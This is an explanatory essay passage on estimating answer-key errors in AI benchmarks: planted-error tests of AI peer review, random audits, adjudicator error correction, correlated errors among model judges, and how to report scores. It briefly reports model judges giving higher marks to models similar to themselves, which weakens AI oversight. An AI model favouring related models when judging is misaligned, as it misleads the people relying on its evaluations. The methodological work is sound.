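In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

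The seven errors that all eleven systems in the results table missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader should have asked about, such as one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The systems all missed these seven because they had the same weakness. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 errors would get past all eleven would have been under 2%.

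Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments not counted as catches were right. Litvak also considers using the catch rates to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If systems catch 10% of a type, the evaluator multiplies the number found by ten. Litvak notes that this fails for types that no system catches, because multiplying a count of zero still gives an estimate of zero.

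Catch rates also depend on how hard the tester makes the errors. For *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), two models planted errors that undermined central claims in machine learning papers, producing 713 test cases. The researchers discarded errors that the same model could find on a fresh reading, and others that looked too easy. Only 632 of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote passed these filters. The best detector, also GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors in the final set when allowed ten guesses per paper, and 9% when allowed one. These models are older than Litvak's, but the filtering probably explains much of the gap.

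The catch rate also depends on the instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors and verified that each was detectable. Two older open models caught 12.1% when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. An evaluator should therefore measure the catch rate with the prompt it will use in the real search.

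Even a careful planting test is likely to underestimate the number of shared errors, because nobody believes the planted errors. Suppose a search catches 70% of planted errors but only 10% of shared errors. If there are 40 shared errors, the search finds 4, and the evaluator divides 4 by 0.7 and concludes that there are about 6.

### Checking a random sample of agreed answers

In the benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model and the answer key agree on 895. The evaluator draws 200 of these at random and sends them all for full adjudication, including those that look obviously right. If 8 prove false, the error rate in the sample is 4%, which implies about 36 shared errors among the 895.

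Another sample of 200 might easily have contained 5 false answers or 12. The 95% interval, which accounts for this chance variation, runs from about 18 to 65, and the true number in the example is 40.

The estimate depends on random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the checked answers prove from what random sampling lets an evaluator infer. Here, 8 false answers out of 200 prove only that the total is between 8 and 703, since nobody has checked the other 695. Random sampling makes totals near either extreme very unlikely. The evaluator can still divide the items into groups, such as by the model's confidence, as long as they select randomly within each group and weight each group's result by the group's size.

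*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind at Amazon. A program had labelled 12,726 product descriptions, and 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) voted on every label. The majority agreed with the program on 11,310 items. An expert checked 400 of these and overturned 12, or 3.0%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. None of the 12 was among the 100 items in the sample on which all 21 judges had agreed. Unanimous items made up a quarter of the sample but about 40% of all the agreed items, and weighting for this lowers the estimated error rate to 2.4%, or roughly 270 wrong labels. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous items is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% among such items.

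Precise estimates take many checks. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), an audit of 30,908 images, 8% of them mislabeled, typically took about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to reach a margin of two percentage points. Someone can check an image label in seconds, but resolving a disputed medical claim may take days.

### When adjudicators miss errors

If the adjudicators catch only 70% of false answers, the 8 they found represent about 11, and the estimate rises from 36 to 51, with an interval of 26 to 93. The 70% is uncertain too. If it came from a test in which they caught 14 of 20 known errors, their real catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, and the estimate anywhere from 78 down to 41.

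Adjudicators may also reject true answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for both kinds of mistake, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It amounts to

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

If adjudicators catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of true answers, the estimated error rate is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 4.3%, or about 39 errors. If they wrongly reject 2% of true answers, the estimate falls to 26 errors. At 4% it falls to zero, because they would reject 8 of 200 answers even if all of them were true. Most of the sampled answers are true, so even a low false alarm rate can account for many of the rejections. A second adjudicator should therefore review every answer that the first one rejects.

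The correction can't help if the checker finds nothing, because the formula then returns zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The same thing happens with any false belief that all the adjudicators hold. The formula also assumes that the catch rate is the same for every item, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges when applying it. Pharmacists might catch 90% of arithmetic slips and none of the errors they learned from the misleading slide about ampules. Dividing by an average catch rate of 70% would still leave those errors out of the estimate.

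### How often models make the same mistake

Evaluators often try to catch more errors by adding judges, usually other language models. If two judges each miss 30% of false answers and their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of false answers get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the share rises to 0.09 + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 21%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different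 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree (a) with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree (e):

CAPA = (a − e) / (1 − e).

If two unrelated models each get 80% of four-option questions right, both will be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so their expected agreement, e, is 65.3%. If they agree on 80% instead, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of just its final choice.

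Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

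In all these measurements, the researchers treat the answer key as correct. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the researchers count that as a shared mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this by removing the 5.5% of items whose keys looked doubtful, and concluded that wrong keys were not the main reason its models erred together. It is harder to check for the opposite problem, where two models repeat an error in the key and the researchers count both as right. None of these studies therefore measures how often models share their evaluators' errors.

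### Choosing a panel of judges

The usual way to summarise a panel is to calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

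Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies:

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
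| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1 / 0.56, or 1.8, independent ones. Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest alone.

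One dissent with a checkable reason is enough to make an answer a candidate error, so an evaluator looking for errors doesn't need a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker or unusual models are useful as a source of dissent, even if they would make a vote worse.

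As on BrainBench, a model's errors usually correlate less with people's errors than with another model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The errors of human committees correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which asked people and models to spot fake legal evidence, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

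But people's and models' errors are far from independent. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found that when models got four-option exam questions wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, against 33% by chance. Telling a model to think differently from people helps little. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested several such prompts on two forecasting tasks, and only one of the 12 combinations made the model's errors negatively correlated with people's.

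Human judges also lose much of their independence if they see the model's work first. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' committees were right 36.7% of the time without seeing the model's answers, compared with only 20.6% for committees whose members had seen three candidate answers from the model.

A sensible small panel would combine a strong model, people who answer without seeing the model's reply, and someone who works only from original records or calculations. The evaluator should measure how often panel members miss the same known errors, and keep sending a random sample of their unanimous answers for full adjudication.

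### Reporting a score when the key may be wrong

The random audit lets the evaluator estimate the model's true score. Of the 895 agreed answers, about 36 are false, which leaves 859. The review of disagreements found 8 more true answers that were marked wrong because they didn't match the key. The estimated true score is therefore 86.7%, with an interval of 83.8% to 88.5%, compared with a measured score of 89.5%. If the adjudicators catch only 70% of false answers, the estimate falls to 85.2%.

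The evaluator has found 18 key errors, 10 among the disagreements and 8 in the random sample. Correcting them gives the model 8 marks and takes away 8, so its score stays at 89.5%. About 28 shared errors probably remain among the unchecked answers, and the corrected key still marks them as right. The evaluator should therefore publish the estimate and its interval next to the score from the corrected key.

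For items that remain doubtful, the key can list a probability for each answer. If adjudicators give "use immediately" a 90% chance of being the right answer to the ampule question and "one hour" a 10% chance, a model that answers "one hour" earns 0.1 of a mark. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting scores separately for items with more and less certain answers, because doubtful items hide the differences between good and bad models.

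If answers count as certain just because experts agree on them, the errors that experts share will end up in the most certain group. The probability assigned to each answer should therefore reflect the kind of evidence behind it.

Every change to the key needs a date and a version number. When Epoch AI announced the faults in FrontierMath, it promised updated scores. It also kept the old version available with a dated list of changes, so readers can tell which version an older score refers to. An evaluator who saves every model's full answers can rescore them without rerunning the models.

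Whether to change old scores depends on why the answer key changed. If the key was always wrong, as with the ampule question, the evaluator should rescore every model that took the test. If the key changed because the world did, the old scores should stay the same. For example, a model that named Ollanta Humala as president of Peru in 2014 was right.
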